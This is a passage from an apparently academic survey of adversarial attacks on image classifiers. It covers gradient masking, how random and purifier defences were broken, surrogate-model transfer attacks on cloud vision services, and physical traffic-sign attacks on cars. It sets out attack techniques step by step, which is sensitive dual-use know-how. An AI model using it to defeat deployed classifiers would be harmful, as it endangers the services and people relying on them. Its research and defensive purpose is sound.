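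When the same calculation is applied to the other cases using the reported figures, the harm from disclosure disappears in 7 of the 11 and is at most 0.27 points in the rest. Total errors are still a sensible measure for a company that cares about overall accuracy, but they are a less direct measure of how well secrecy protects against an attack.

### What obscurity is worth

The best argument for obscurity is that real attackers may use worse strategies than the game assumes. According to Fenaux and colleagues, many published evaluations build their attacks only on ordinary surrogates. Against such an attacker, a company that quietly deploys a defended model gains much more than a fraction of a point. With VNI-FGSM, the model's error rate is 30.01% instead of 36.41% on ImageNet, and 15.68% instead of 29.47% on CIFAR-10. Secrecy takes almost no effort and doesn't prevent the company from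 using other defences. The deepfake results also show that each further secret, such as the backbone or the pretraining, gives the attacker another chance to choose badly.

Fenaux and colleagues also argue that transfer attacks without queries are the main remaining threat when a company keeps its weights private and limits queries. An attacker who then has only one attempt and picks the wrong surrogate can't correct the mistake. The researchers accept that obscurity is not enough on its own, and claim only that it can add to other protection.

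That claim is reasonable, but their broader conclusion, that transparency about AI systems can be at odds with security, rests on effects of about one point or less when the attacker reasons well. They give no margin of error for these effects, and the ImageNet results for defended targets are averages over only 17 models. Deploying a defence lowers the error rate far more than hiding it does. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet and an attacker who knows whether the model is defended, a defended model's error rate is 21.75 points lower than an ordinary one's, about 64 times the benefit of secrecy in the same game.

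The larger gains from hiding whether the target is defended also depend on attackers using undefended surrogates. Attackers can easily switch, because defended surrogates are free to download and using one takes no knowledge of the target. The game also limits the attacker to one kind of surrogate and one version of each image. An attacker who can submit two versions, one built on each kind of surrogate, will fool the target at least as often as an attacker who knows whether it is defended and submits only the matching version.

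## Experiments on defences that hide gradients or add randomness

Some defences, by design or by accident, make the gradients computed from the target's weights useless, so an attack can fail even when the attacker has those weights. Others change the input or the model at random, so the attacker's gradient comes from a different random draw than the one used to classify the image. Both kinds of defence, like keeping the model private, deprive the attacker of a gradient to follow, but the attacker can try to get one from a surrogate model.

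### How a loss surface can mislead an attacker

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ that starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The classifier's score is $0.5 - x$, and its answer is correct as long as the score is positive. The score's slope is −1, so the attacker increases $x$ and causes an error once $x$ passes 0.5.

Now let the defender round $x$ to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying it. The score becomes a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step, so the gradient gives no direction at all, but the classifier is still wrong at $x = 1$. Alternatively, the defender could add a small ripple to the score:

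$$s(x) = 0.5 - x + 0.02\,\sin(200x).$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.02, but it is steep enough to make the total slope at $x = 0$ equal to $-1 + 0.02 \times 200 = +3$. An attacker who follows this gradient and uses the whole budget in one step moves left to $x = -1$, where the score is about 1.5 and the classifier is safer than before.

Neither change has much effect on which inputs fool the classifier. An attacker who trains a surrogate for the same task, without the rounding or the ripple, will probably get a smooth score that falls to the right, and an attack based on that score will also work on the defended model. Researchers call this gradient masking because the defence hides useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. One symptom is that transfer attacks do better than attacks using the model's own gradients. This should not happen if the tester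 has done both well, since an attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can.

### A network that learned to mask its gradients

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found this symptom in Inception v3, a large ImageNet network whose developers had not tried to hide its gradients. They had trained it on adversarial examples made with a one-step attack, because iterated attacks took too much computation at that scale. This training lowers the network's loss on examples that the one-step attack produces from the network's own gradients. The network can reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the one-step attack produces weak examples.

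The measurements supported the second possibility. The one-step perturbation had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 with the perturbation from an iterated attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 0.02 on the adversarially trained version. The surface was sharply curved close to the image, as in the ripple example. It had not become flat, since the average gradient was larger than before (0.17 against 0.10).

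With a budget of 16/256, the one-step attack raised the trained network's error rate from 22.0% to only 26.6%. The same attack computed on an undefended network, Inception v4, raised it to 36.3%, so the attack was more effective without access to the trained network's weights than with it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues then improved the white-box attack by moving the image half the budget in a random direction, to get away from the curved region, before taking the gradient step. This raised the error rate to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two ordinary gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image.

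Masking also makes the network a worse surrogate. Inception v4's error rate was 31.1% on one-step examples built on the masked Inception v3, compared with 39.2% on those built on the ordinary Inception v3. An attacker who downloads a masked network and uses it naively will get poor results, and might wrongly conclude that the target is robust.

### MagNet's pool of autoencoders

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, deliberately hid part of the system. They accepted that an attacker might know the classifier's weights, and placed a separate defence in front of it, built from autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce normal images. If an autoencoder reproduces an image badly, a detector rejects the image as abnormal. Otherwise, a "reformer" passes the autoencoder's version to the classifier, in the hope that this version no longer contains the small perturbation.

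An attacker who knew the autoencoders could defeat this defence completely by treating the whole pipeline as one network. Meng and Chen therefore trained a collection of autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling each other, and proposed picking one at random for every session or even every image. The choice would serve as a secret key, an idea they borrowed from cryptography. An attacker would then have to find an example that fooled every autoencoder, which Meng and Chen expected to become harder as the collection grew. In their tests, the classifier had 0% accuracy on strong adversarial examples when the attacker knew the autoencoder and 80% when the attacker did not.

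This relied on an assumption that they stated openly, that an example built against one autoencoder would seldom work against another. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested it with a transfer attack. The defender had 16 autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and looked for the smallest change that would give every one of them the chosen wrong label $t$ without setting off any detector:

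$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|^2 + c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\,-\kappa\Big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

$R_j$ is the $j$-th reformer, $Z$ gives the classifier's raw scores, and $D_j$ is a detector that rejects an image when its output exceeds $\tau_j$. Two safety margins helped the adversarial examples transfer. With $\kappa = 1$, the wrong label's raw score had to exceed every other label's by at least 1. The attacker's copies of the detectors were also stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%, so an example that passed the copies was likely to pass the originals.

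| Dataset | System | Attack success rate (targeted) | Average change (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet, autoencoders unknown | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet, autoencoders unknown | 100% | 0.45 |

With the choice hidden, the attacker needed perturbations 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10, but almost all attacks still succeeded. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned their settings, so a careful attacker could probably succeed with smaller perturbations. They concluded that an attacker who knows what kind of defence is in place should build the attack on a local copy of that defence rather than on an undefended model.

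Some attacks work even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. *MagNet* resisted Carlini and Wagner's original attack under this condition, but *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that an equally unaware attacker could get past it with perturbations that keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small.

The same objection applies to other defences that draw on a private pool. The key-based transformations of Taran and colleagues protect a model only if perturbations made against copies trained with other keys fail against it. Replacing the deployed model every day makes answers to old queries less useful to an attacker, but it does not stop a perturbation that already works on most of the models the defender could have chosen. A pool is more secure when different perturbations fool its different models, but training the models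 from different starting points, or with a mild penalty for similarity, does not make them differ very much in this way.

### Two ways around a broken gradient

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* turned such one-off attacks into general methods. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three ways a defence can make gradients useless. It can include a step that has no proper derivative, such as rounding. It can be random, so that each gradient reflects one draw. It can also run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

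Their answer to a step without a derivative is to keep it when computing the model's output and to replace it when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence cleans up the image with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

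In the rounding example, the attacker rounds $x$, finds the direction that lowers the classifier's score at the rounded value, and moves the unrounded $x$ in that direction. When $g$ changes the image more than slightly, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of $g$. Each step is a little inaccurate, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

For random defences they average the gradient over draws. Let $t$ be a transformation drawn from the defender's distribution $T$. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

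$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(f(t_k(x)),y).$$

Transfer attackers do the same calculation when they resize or rotate copies of an image on their own surrogate. They choose transformations that seem likely to help, whereas here the attacker uses the defender's transformations. One of the defences randomly drops units inside the network, and averaging ten gradients per step was enough against it.

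Random resizing and padding illustrates how little the number of possible draws matters. The defence scales an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of these and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% by averaging over fresh draws, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on ten draws out of ten. The attacker did not need to guess the draw, because a single perturbation worked for practically all of them.

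The team applied these methods to nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading conference. Their designers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access, but none came with a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table shows how large the corrections were for four of them. Each row uses the perturbation limit that the defence's designers had set.

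| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' own attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels become strings of ones and zeros), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or after dropping pixels | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model "purifies" the image) | 46% | 9% |

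The image-rebuilding defence's designers had thought the attacker's ignorance of the random draw was particularly important. There had already been a warning about thermometer encoding, because adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model had reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept against its designers' white-box attack. Its corrected accuracy of 30% is also lower than the around 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding at the same budget. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training.

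Other symptoms listed in *Obfuscated Gradients* include one-step attacks beating iterated ones, random search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and success rates that don't rise with a larger perturbation budget or don't reach 100% when the budget is unlimited.

All these attackers knew the weights, so the results show only that a random or non-differentiable step usually adds very little protection when the rest of the system is public. An attacker without the weights could use the same methods on a surrogate that includes a copy of the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet.

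### Larger random transformations

One response to these attacks was to add much more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, applies randomly selected image transformations in a random order and at random strengths. The transformations come from ten groups, including noise, blurring, swirling, zooming, colour changes and JPEG compression. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that choosing $k$ of $n$ transformations in order gives $n!/(n-k)!$ possible sequences. Choosing five of ten gives 30,240, before counting the random strengths. BaRT's designers reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences on ImageNet.

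*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) studied BaRT because it was one of the few defences that kept some robustness under tailored attacks, with 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) asked how much of the original result was due to a weak attack. Many of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so its designers had trained small networks to imitate them and taken gradients through those networks. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and compared several ways of getting the gradient. Every attack had a budget of 16/255 and averaged over random draws.

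| How the attack obtained gradients | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Through imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treating every transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.1% |

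Using the imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each pixel of an imitation network's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and enlarging an image can move its contents much further.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defence of this type, using only differentiable transformations and an automatic search for their settings. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 89.0% without an attack, 70.8% under the usual averaged attack, and 85.5% under AutoAttack adapted to average over draws. An attack with a different loss function and optimiser, which drew partly on work on transfer attacks, reduced accuracy to 6.3%. A company that had tested the defence only with the standard tools would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to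 the variance of the gradients. An average over a few draws is a noisy estimate, and an attack that handles noise badly can fail even when the defence is not robust.

On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, with 33.8% accuracy under the usual attack and 29.9% under the new one. Adding adversarial training helped there, but the combination still did worse than adversarial training of a fixed network.

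Gao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that many random defences used so little randomness that a standard gradient attack could succeed without averaging over random draws. They also described a trade-off between accuracy and protection. Developers normally train the classifier on transformed images to keep it accurate, but this teaches it to give the same answer whatever the draw. A classifier that had learned this perfectly would behave like a fixed one, so the randomness would not protect it.

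Randomness also makes success harder to measure. If the defence makes a new random draw for each answer, an attacker can keep trying, as Lucas and colleagues pointed out, so a defence that looks adequate against a single attempt may be poor in use. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests in which the attacker had the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that BaRT's original evaluation included no black-box attacks, although claims about randomness are often meant for that situation.

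### Learning a smooth copy of a random model

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked masked and random defences without the weights, the training data or, in most cases, any knowledge of the defence. Their attacker can send images to the target and read its logits, the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The attack works as follows:

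1. Take the images to be attacked and make several copies of each, with different amounts of random noise.
2. Send the noisy copies to the target and record the logits.
3. Train an ordinary, smooth network to reproduce those logits.
4. Run a gradient attack on this surrogate, and after every step check whether the current image fools the target.
5. Once it does, keep the image and search for a smaller change. If it never does, start again with a larger safety margin.

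The surrogate is trained to minimise the squared difference between its own logits and the target's:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(Z_j^{\text{target}}(x_i+r_i)-Z_j^{\text{sub}}(x_i+r_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the added noise, $N$ the number of noisy images and $K$ the number of classes. The noise shows the surrogate how the target's scores change around each image, including in places where its gradient is misleading. The squared loss also deals with random defences. If the target's logit for an input depends on a random draw $\omega$, then for any surrogate output $s$

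$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[(Z(x;\omega)-s)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\omega[Z(x;\omega)]-s\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big[Z(x;\omega)\big].$$

The surrogate cannot change the variance in the target's logits, so its best output is their average. A well-trained surrogate has therefore averaged over the target's random draws, and its ordinary gradient approximates the averaged gradient that Athalye and colleagues compute from the weights.

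In a test on an undefended MNIST model, the noise halved the average perturbation, from 3.10 to 1.57 in the Euclidean norm. An attacker with full access needed 1.25. Hashemi and colleagues then attacked four defences and compared the results with two older methods, Papernot and colleagues' surrogate trained on labels and an attack that used four locally trained networks and no queries. The table gives the best success rate for each method, with the average Euclidean perturbation in brackets.

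| Defence | Stochastic substitute training | Surrogate trained on labels | Four local networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification (half of the pixels set to zero at random) | 100% (2.13) | 47% (5.15) | 93% (6.31) |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 100% (2.79) | 69% (13.12) | 39% (7.47) |
| SafetyNet (detects adversarial inputs) | 98% (3.37) | 0% | 17% (5.58) |
| Defense-GAN (rebuilds the image with a generative model) | 100% (3.23) | 7% (6.25) | 18% (6.33) |

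An attack on random feature nullification counted as successful if the model got the same image wrong in more than half of 100 runs. The change of 13.12 in the second row made the images hard to recognise, even for people.

The new attack has large advantages in this comparison. The older methods built their examples in advance. Hashemi and colleagues' attacker tested up to 900 candidates for most images, or 1,800 for thermometer encoding, and kept one that worked. The surrogate was also trained on the images under attack. Training took 70,000 queries for random feature nullification and 320,000 for thermometer encoding, which used four surrogates with 80,000 noisy images each. A service that returned only labels would block the method as described, and a limit on queries would slow it down. For Defense-GAN, the first version of the attack succeeded on 80% of only 15 images, because the generative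 model removed most of the noise before the images reached the classifier. The 100% in the table comes from a surrogate trained on noisy images with their true labels, so the attacker queried the target only to check candidates.

Keeping the weights, the defence and its random draws all secret did not protect the model from an attacker who could read its logits and try repeatedly. The other two methods had weaker results, which suggests that limiting what the model returns and how often it answers gave more protection than the masking did.

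### Training that does reduce transfer

Masking changes how easily an attacker can find adversarial examples on the target itself. To resist examples built on the attacker's surrogates, a model has to stop making the mistakes it shares with them. Adversarial training removes some of these shared mistakes, as Djilani and colleagues showed by comparing an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to defend against transfer attacks. Some of the adversarial examples used in training come from other networks, which stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken these examples by changing its own loss surface, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for perturbations of up to 16/256. The last column is the worst result from a set of attacks built on networks that weren't used in training.

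| Network | Unaltered images | One-step attack with the network's own gradients | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, trained on its own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
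| Inception ResNet v2, trained on its own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For the larger network, the worst transfer attack added less than seven percentage points of error. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by between 0.6 and 2.2 points, and Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the training data instead of 187. Adding a third fixed network helped little against transfer attacks and made Inception v3 more vulnerable to the one-step white-box attack. The networks also remained vulnerable to iterated attacks by anyone with the weights, so keeping the weights secret does offer some protection after this kind of training. However, the strongest transfer attack in the tests was the plain one-step method, and the much better methods developed later could well do more damage.

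A public competition in 2017 was a more independent test, because other teams designed the attacks and could not query the defences. The larger ensemble-trained network came first among 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on an easy set of images. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues then released it, so attackers could use its weights in later rounds. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Another team randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted, including those that used the network's weights. Randomness apparently helped when it was added to a network with some real robustness and the attackers could not try again.

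Other methods train several networks to fail in different ways. *DVERGE* (2020) alters an image slightly so that one network misclassifies it, then trains the other networks to label it correctly. Each network thus learns to ignore the fragile features that the others use. *TRS* (2021) instead penalises networks whose input gradients point in similar directions, and also keeps their loss surfaces smooth. It needs both parts because the cosine between two gradients predicts transfer only while the loss is nearly linear. Without smoothing, two networks could have gradients at right angles at the original image and still share errors a short distance away. These methods go further than MagNet's penalty because they separate the networks' errors and not just their outputs. But they only separate networks within the defender's own group, and an attacker's surrogate from outside the group may share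 weaknesses with several of them.

*PubDef* (2023) assumes that most attackers will download a public model to use as their surrogate. The defender therefore trains the private model on adversarial examples built on a selection of public models. On ImageNet, the resulting model had 62% accuracy under the strongest of the transfer attacks tested, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Without an attack, it had 78% accuracy, two points less than an undefended model. For a company whose weights really are private, this is a much better trade-off than ordinary adversarial training. However, the defence depends on the attacker using something like the expected surrogates, and it was not designed for an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target model's outputs.

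### Weaknesses that defences share

The gains above also depend on attackers not having a good copy of the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined how well one defence can stand in for another when the attacker makes no queries. Much of it concerns purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Some are simple filters, and newer ones use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it step by step.

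The researchers used an iterated attack to build perturbations through one lightweight diffusion purifier, DDIM, averaging five random draws per step. They kept the perturbations within a small budget of 4/255 and tested them on systems with other purifiers. The table shows error rates for five of the eight targets. For comparison, it also includes an attack built without the purifier and one built through a simple filter that adds noise and blurs the image.

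| Target's purifier | No attack | Attack ignoring the purifier | Built through noise and blur | Built through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 39.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 16.2% | 91.2% |

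The attack that ignored the purifier had almost no success against the three diffusion purifiers in the table, but it raised the error rate of another, MimicDiffusion, from 7.6% to 24.8%. An attacker who knew only that some purifier was in use, and used a strong public one as a stand-in, succeeded more than half the time on every target. One perturbation works on most of these purifiers, so drawing one at random from the collection would add little protection. The attack took about 2.3 minutes per image.

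The paper reports an average success rate of 80.4%, but this includes a system with no purifier. Without that system, the average is 79.5%, and the systems with purifiers misclassify about 7% of the images even when nobody attacks. A more important limit is that every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The researchers fixed the classifier to isolate the purifier's effect, and they point out that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, as the poor results from the blurring filter confirm. But as in the MagNet experiment, only the cleaning step was secret. Attacks would probably succeed less often against a company that also kept its classifier private.

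For adversarially trained classifiers, transfer was much weaker than the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", suggests. Plain iterated attacks at 4/255 transferred between four robust ImageNet networks with different architectures on an average of only 5.8% of images. When the attacker had the target's weights, the same attack succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0%. OPS, the strongest transfer method in the comparison, did no better than the plain attack. Seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against a robust one on only 0.4% to 2.2% of images. Robust classifiers do share some weaknesses, but an attacker without the weights still loses most of the success that having them would allow.

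Attacks transferred better between robust versions of one image encoder, the component that reads pictures for a language model. The researchers attacked a system that answers questions about images and changed only its encoder. When the target used a robust encoder called SimCLIP, an attack built on another, FARE, succeeded on 11.6% of the questions, compared with 12.8% for an attack built on SimCLIP itself. Attacks between either of these and a third robust encoder, TeCoA, succeeded on only 6.0% to 7.0% of the questions, about half the rate of an attack built on the target's own encoder. Hiding which robust encoder was in use would therefore have given SimCLIP very little protection against the FARE attack, but it would have roughly halved the attacker's success in the pairings with TeCoA. The encoders' shared architecture and the otherwise identical system probably helped the attacks to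 transfer.

The perturbation budget strongly affected all of these conclusions. Between ordinary classifiers, OPS transferred on 71.9% of the images at 16/255 and on 14.3% at 4/255. Djilani and colleagues and *Defense That Attacks* disagree about using robust surrogates against ordinary targets, and they used different budgets. At 16/255, a plain attack on a robust transformer fooled four ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of the images. At 4/255, a plain attack on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6%. The surrogates also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget, but it suggests that the budget accounts for part of the disagreement.

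The study tested transfer only within each type of defence, not from a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier. A defender who chooses at random between the two types might therefore do better than one who chooses among purifiers. An attacker could respond by building one perturbation against both types.

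## Tests on deployed classifiers, and reported incidents

Laboratory researchers usually know which labels the target can return and what its training data looked like. Papernot and colleagues knew both when they attacked models at MetaMind, Amazon and Google, because they had uploaded the training images themselves. An attacker facing a company's own image service knows neither, because the provider trains on private data and uses its own labels. The provider may also resize or compress an image before classifying it. The classifier may be only one part of a product that combines several models, stores earlier answers or sends doubtful cases to a person.

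It can be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a baseball photograph that Amazon's service labeled "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three labels are reasonable, but a test that checked only the top one would count the result as a mistake. For an image of the digit zero, the service returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but not the digit itself.

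### Clarifai

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* and tested it on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models and training data they did not know. They judged success by eye. Clarifai labelled all 100 of their original photographs acceptably. They then submitted 400 altered versions, 200 built to produce a chosen wrong label and 200 to produce any wrong label. Half of each group came from a single surrogate, VGG-16, and half from an ensemble of four networks.

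Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai. Among the targeted examples, 57% of those built on VGG-16 and 76% of those built on the ensemble made it return labels unrelated to the picture. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 2% of the VGG-16 examples and 18% of the ensemble examples. The same ensemble examples had made ResNet-152, a laboratory network left out of the ensemble, return the exact target label for 38% of images. The ensemble examples' targeted success rate on Clarifai was therefore less than half their laboratory rate, even though near misses counted as successes there.

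The ensemble examples were heavily altered, with a root-mean-square change of about 31 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under the usual max-norm limit of 16, that figure cannot exceed 16. Liu and colleagues report no test of random noise on Clarifai, so some of the 76% may be due to the poor quality of the altered pictures. Poor picture quality is less likely to explain the 18%, because random noise never produced the chosen label on any of their laboratory networks.

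### Four cloud services

Mao and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a rule. For each ImageNet class $c$, they looked at a service's answers to unaltered pictures and chose by hand a set $M_c$ of labels that they would accept as correct. A response $P$ is a list of labels $l$ with confidence scores $s$, and

$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{some } (l,s)\in P \text{ has } l\in M_c \text{ and } s>\sigma .$$

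Mao and colleagues set the threshold $\sigma$ at 50% for Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, and at 10% for Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun, which give many of their labels low scores. They counted an attack as causing a misclassification if no label that met the threshold matched the correct class. The results therefore depend on the threshold and on which labels count as a match. With a 50% threshold, an attack that lowers "Baseball" to 40% but leaves "Sports" at 60% causes a misclassification if only "Baseball" counts as correct, but not if "Sports" is also accepted, as it was in this study.

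They trained surrogates on about 5,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, varying the architecture, depth, pretraining and training method, and ran nine attacks on them. This gave 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, each applied to 200 images. The max-norm budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, which left faint, sometimes visible noise. The first two columns of results average over the 162 combinations with ResNet surrogates.

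| Service | Correct class no longer matches | Surrogate's wrong class matches | Correct class no longer matches, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

An attacker who picked one of these combinations at random would therefore have fooled the services on 6% to 23% of images. These rates include any mistakes the services make on the unaltered images. Mao and colleagues advise against using the rates to rank the providers, because the rates depend on the chosen classes, labels and thresholds. In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, average success rates were 3% to 12% on the three services that offered it.

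The last column comes from an attack that used no gradients. Mao and colleagues randomly moved every colour value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 such patterns per image until one fooled a surrogate. These patterns did better than the average gradient attack on all four services. They also did better than the one-step gradient attack, which succeeded roughly 30% of the time on Google and 14% on AWS, according to the study's regression. This may be partly because the images for which a random pattern fooled the surrogate were easier to attack. Even so, the result suggests that much of the success in the first column came from the services' sensitivity to noise rather than the surrogate's gradients. Li's random changes to network traffic had a similar effect on a language model.

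### Laboratory conclusions that did not carry over

Mao and colleagues present their second column as evidence against earlier laboratory findings that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But their target was whichever of ten classes the surrogate happened to choose, and an attack counted as a success even if the service also returned the correct class. That is why Aliyun's rate is higher in the second column than in the first. An attacker who needs the service to return a particular wrong answer without the correct one has a harder task.

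One laboratory study had found that VGG networks made the best surrogates, but no architecture was consistently best against the cloud services. Pretraining made surrogates about 5% more accurate. It lowered the rate at which attacks made the target misclassify by 1.8 percentage points, but raised the rate at which the target chose the same wrong class as the surrogate by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between a surrogate and a target is hard to define usefully. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their extracted copies could agree closely with the target and still produce weak attacks.

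Simpler surrogates were also not always better. For object recognition, the depth of a ResNet made no difference, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about eight points. Mao and colleagues contrast this with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple surrogates. But by "simple", Demontis and colleagues meant smooth, heavily regularised models, and Mao and colleagues did not measure smoothness because it would have taken too much computation. Their study also seems to have used only one trained network for each VGG depth, so VGG-16's advantage might disappear if the networks were retrained.

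Attackers often require a minimum margin between the surrogate's top two scores, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet. On the cloud services, a larger margin in raw scores did not reliably help, but attacks succeeded more often when the margin in the surrogate's probabilities was larger. Raw scores have no fixed scale, since doubling the weights and bias of a network's last layer doubles every margin without changing any predicted class. A margin of 60 can therefore mean different things for two surrogates.

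Mao and colleagues also found that the Euclidean size of a perturbation (correlations above 0.8) predicted misclassification much better than its max norm (at most 0.41). But most of the attacks used the same max-norm limit, so the max norm had little room to vary, which made a strong correlation unlikely.

One laboratory finding held on these services, where the one-step attack beat its iterated version by about seven points and attacks that searched for the smallest possible change did worst. None of the nine attacks used momentum or the averaging over transformed images that produced the highest success rates in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so a skilled attacker could probably have done better. Amazon states that its service keeps learning from new data, so the rates apply only to the services as Mao and colleagues tested them.

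### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A car's sign-recognition system is harder to reach than a cloud service because the attacker has to print something and place it by the road. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs without access to the car's model and reported that the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving.

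*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some of these attacks hide a real sign from the car, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there. Some attacks developed on academic models succeeded every time against a particular function of certain commercial systems, but they did not generalise to the others. The overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected from the academic results. This is compatible with the 2019 result, since an attack can work reliably on one car and fail on most others.

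The researchers suggest that one major reason is "spatial memorization", a design common in today's commercial systems. If a system remembers a sign once it has recognised it, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed on every reading. Suppose the camera reads a stop sign 20 times as the car approaches, and the attack hides it on 95% of readings, independently of one another. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability

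$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 .$$

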